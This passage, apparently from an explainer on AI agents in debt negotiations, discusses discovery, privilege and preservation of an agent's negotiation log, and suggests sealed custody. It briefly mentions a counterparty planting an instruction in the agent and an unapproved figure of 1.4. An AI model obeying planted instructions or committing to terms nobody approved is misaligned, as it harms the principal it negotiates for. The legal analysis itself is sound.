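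The same record could hurt C. If the deal ends in court, A can ask for relevant documents, and C's include the 9, the payroll date and each time C's agent considered accepting less. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a separate rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but neither clearly covers an agent's negotiations over price.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative, under terms that gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. The result might differ for an agent that C's lawyer runs on a confidential system, although a commercial negotiation doesn't become legal advice just because a lawyer is copied in.

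Deleting the log is usually worse. A creditor that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and in a contested restructuring that duty may start before the first offer. Without the log, C also couldn't show that A had planted an instruction or that nobody had approved the 1.4.

C's owner can reduce the exposure by keeping legal advice in a separate system under the lawyer's control and giving the agent only the instructions that follow from it. If C later relies on part of that advice to prove a mistake, it may have to disclose the rest. For commercially sensitive entries, a court can limit access to the other side's lawyers. During the talks, an independent custodian can hold a sealed copy of the log and give A only its fingerprint. This lets A check later that nobody has rewritten the log, without learning the 9 while C is still asking for 14.
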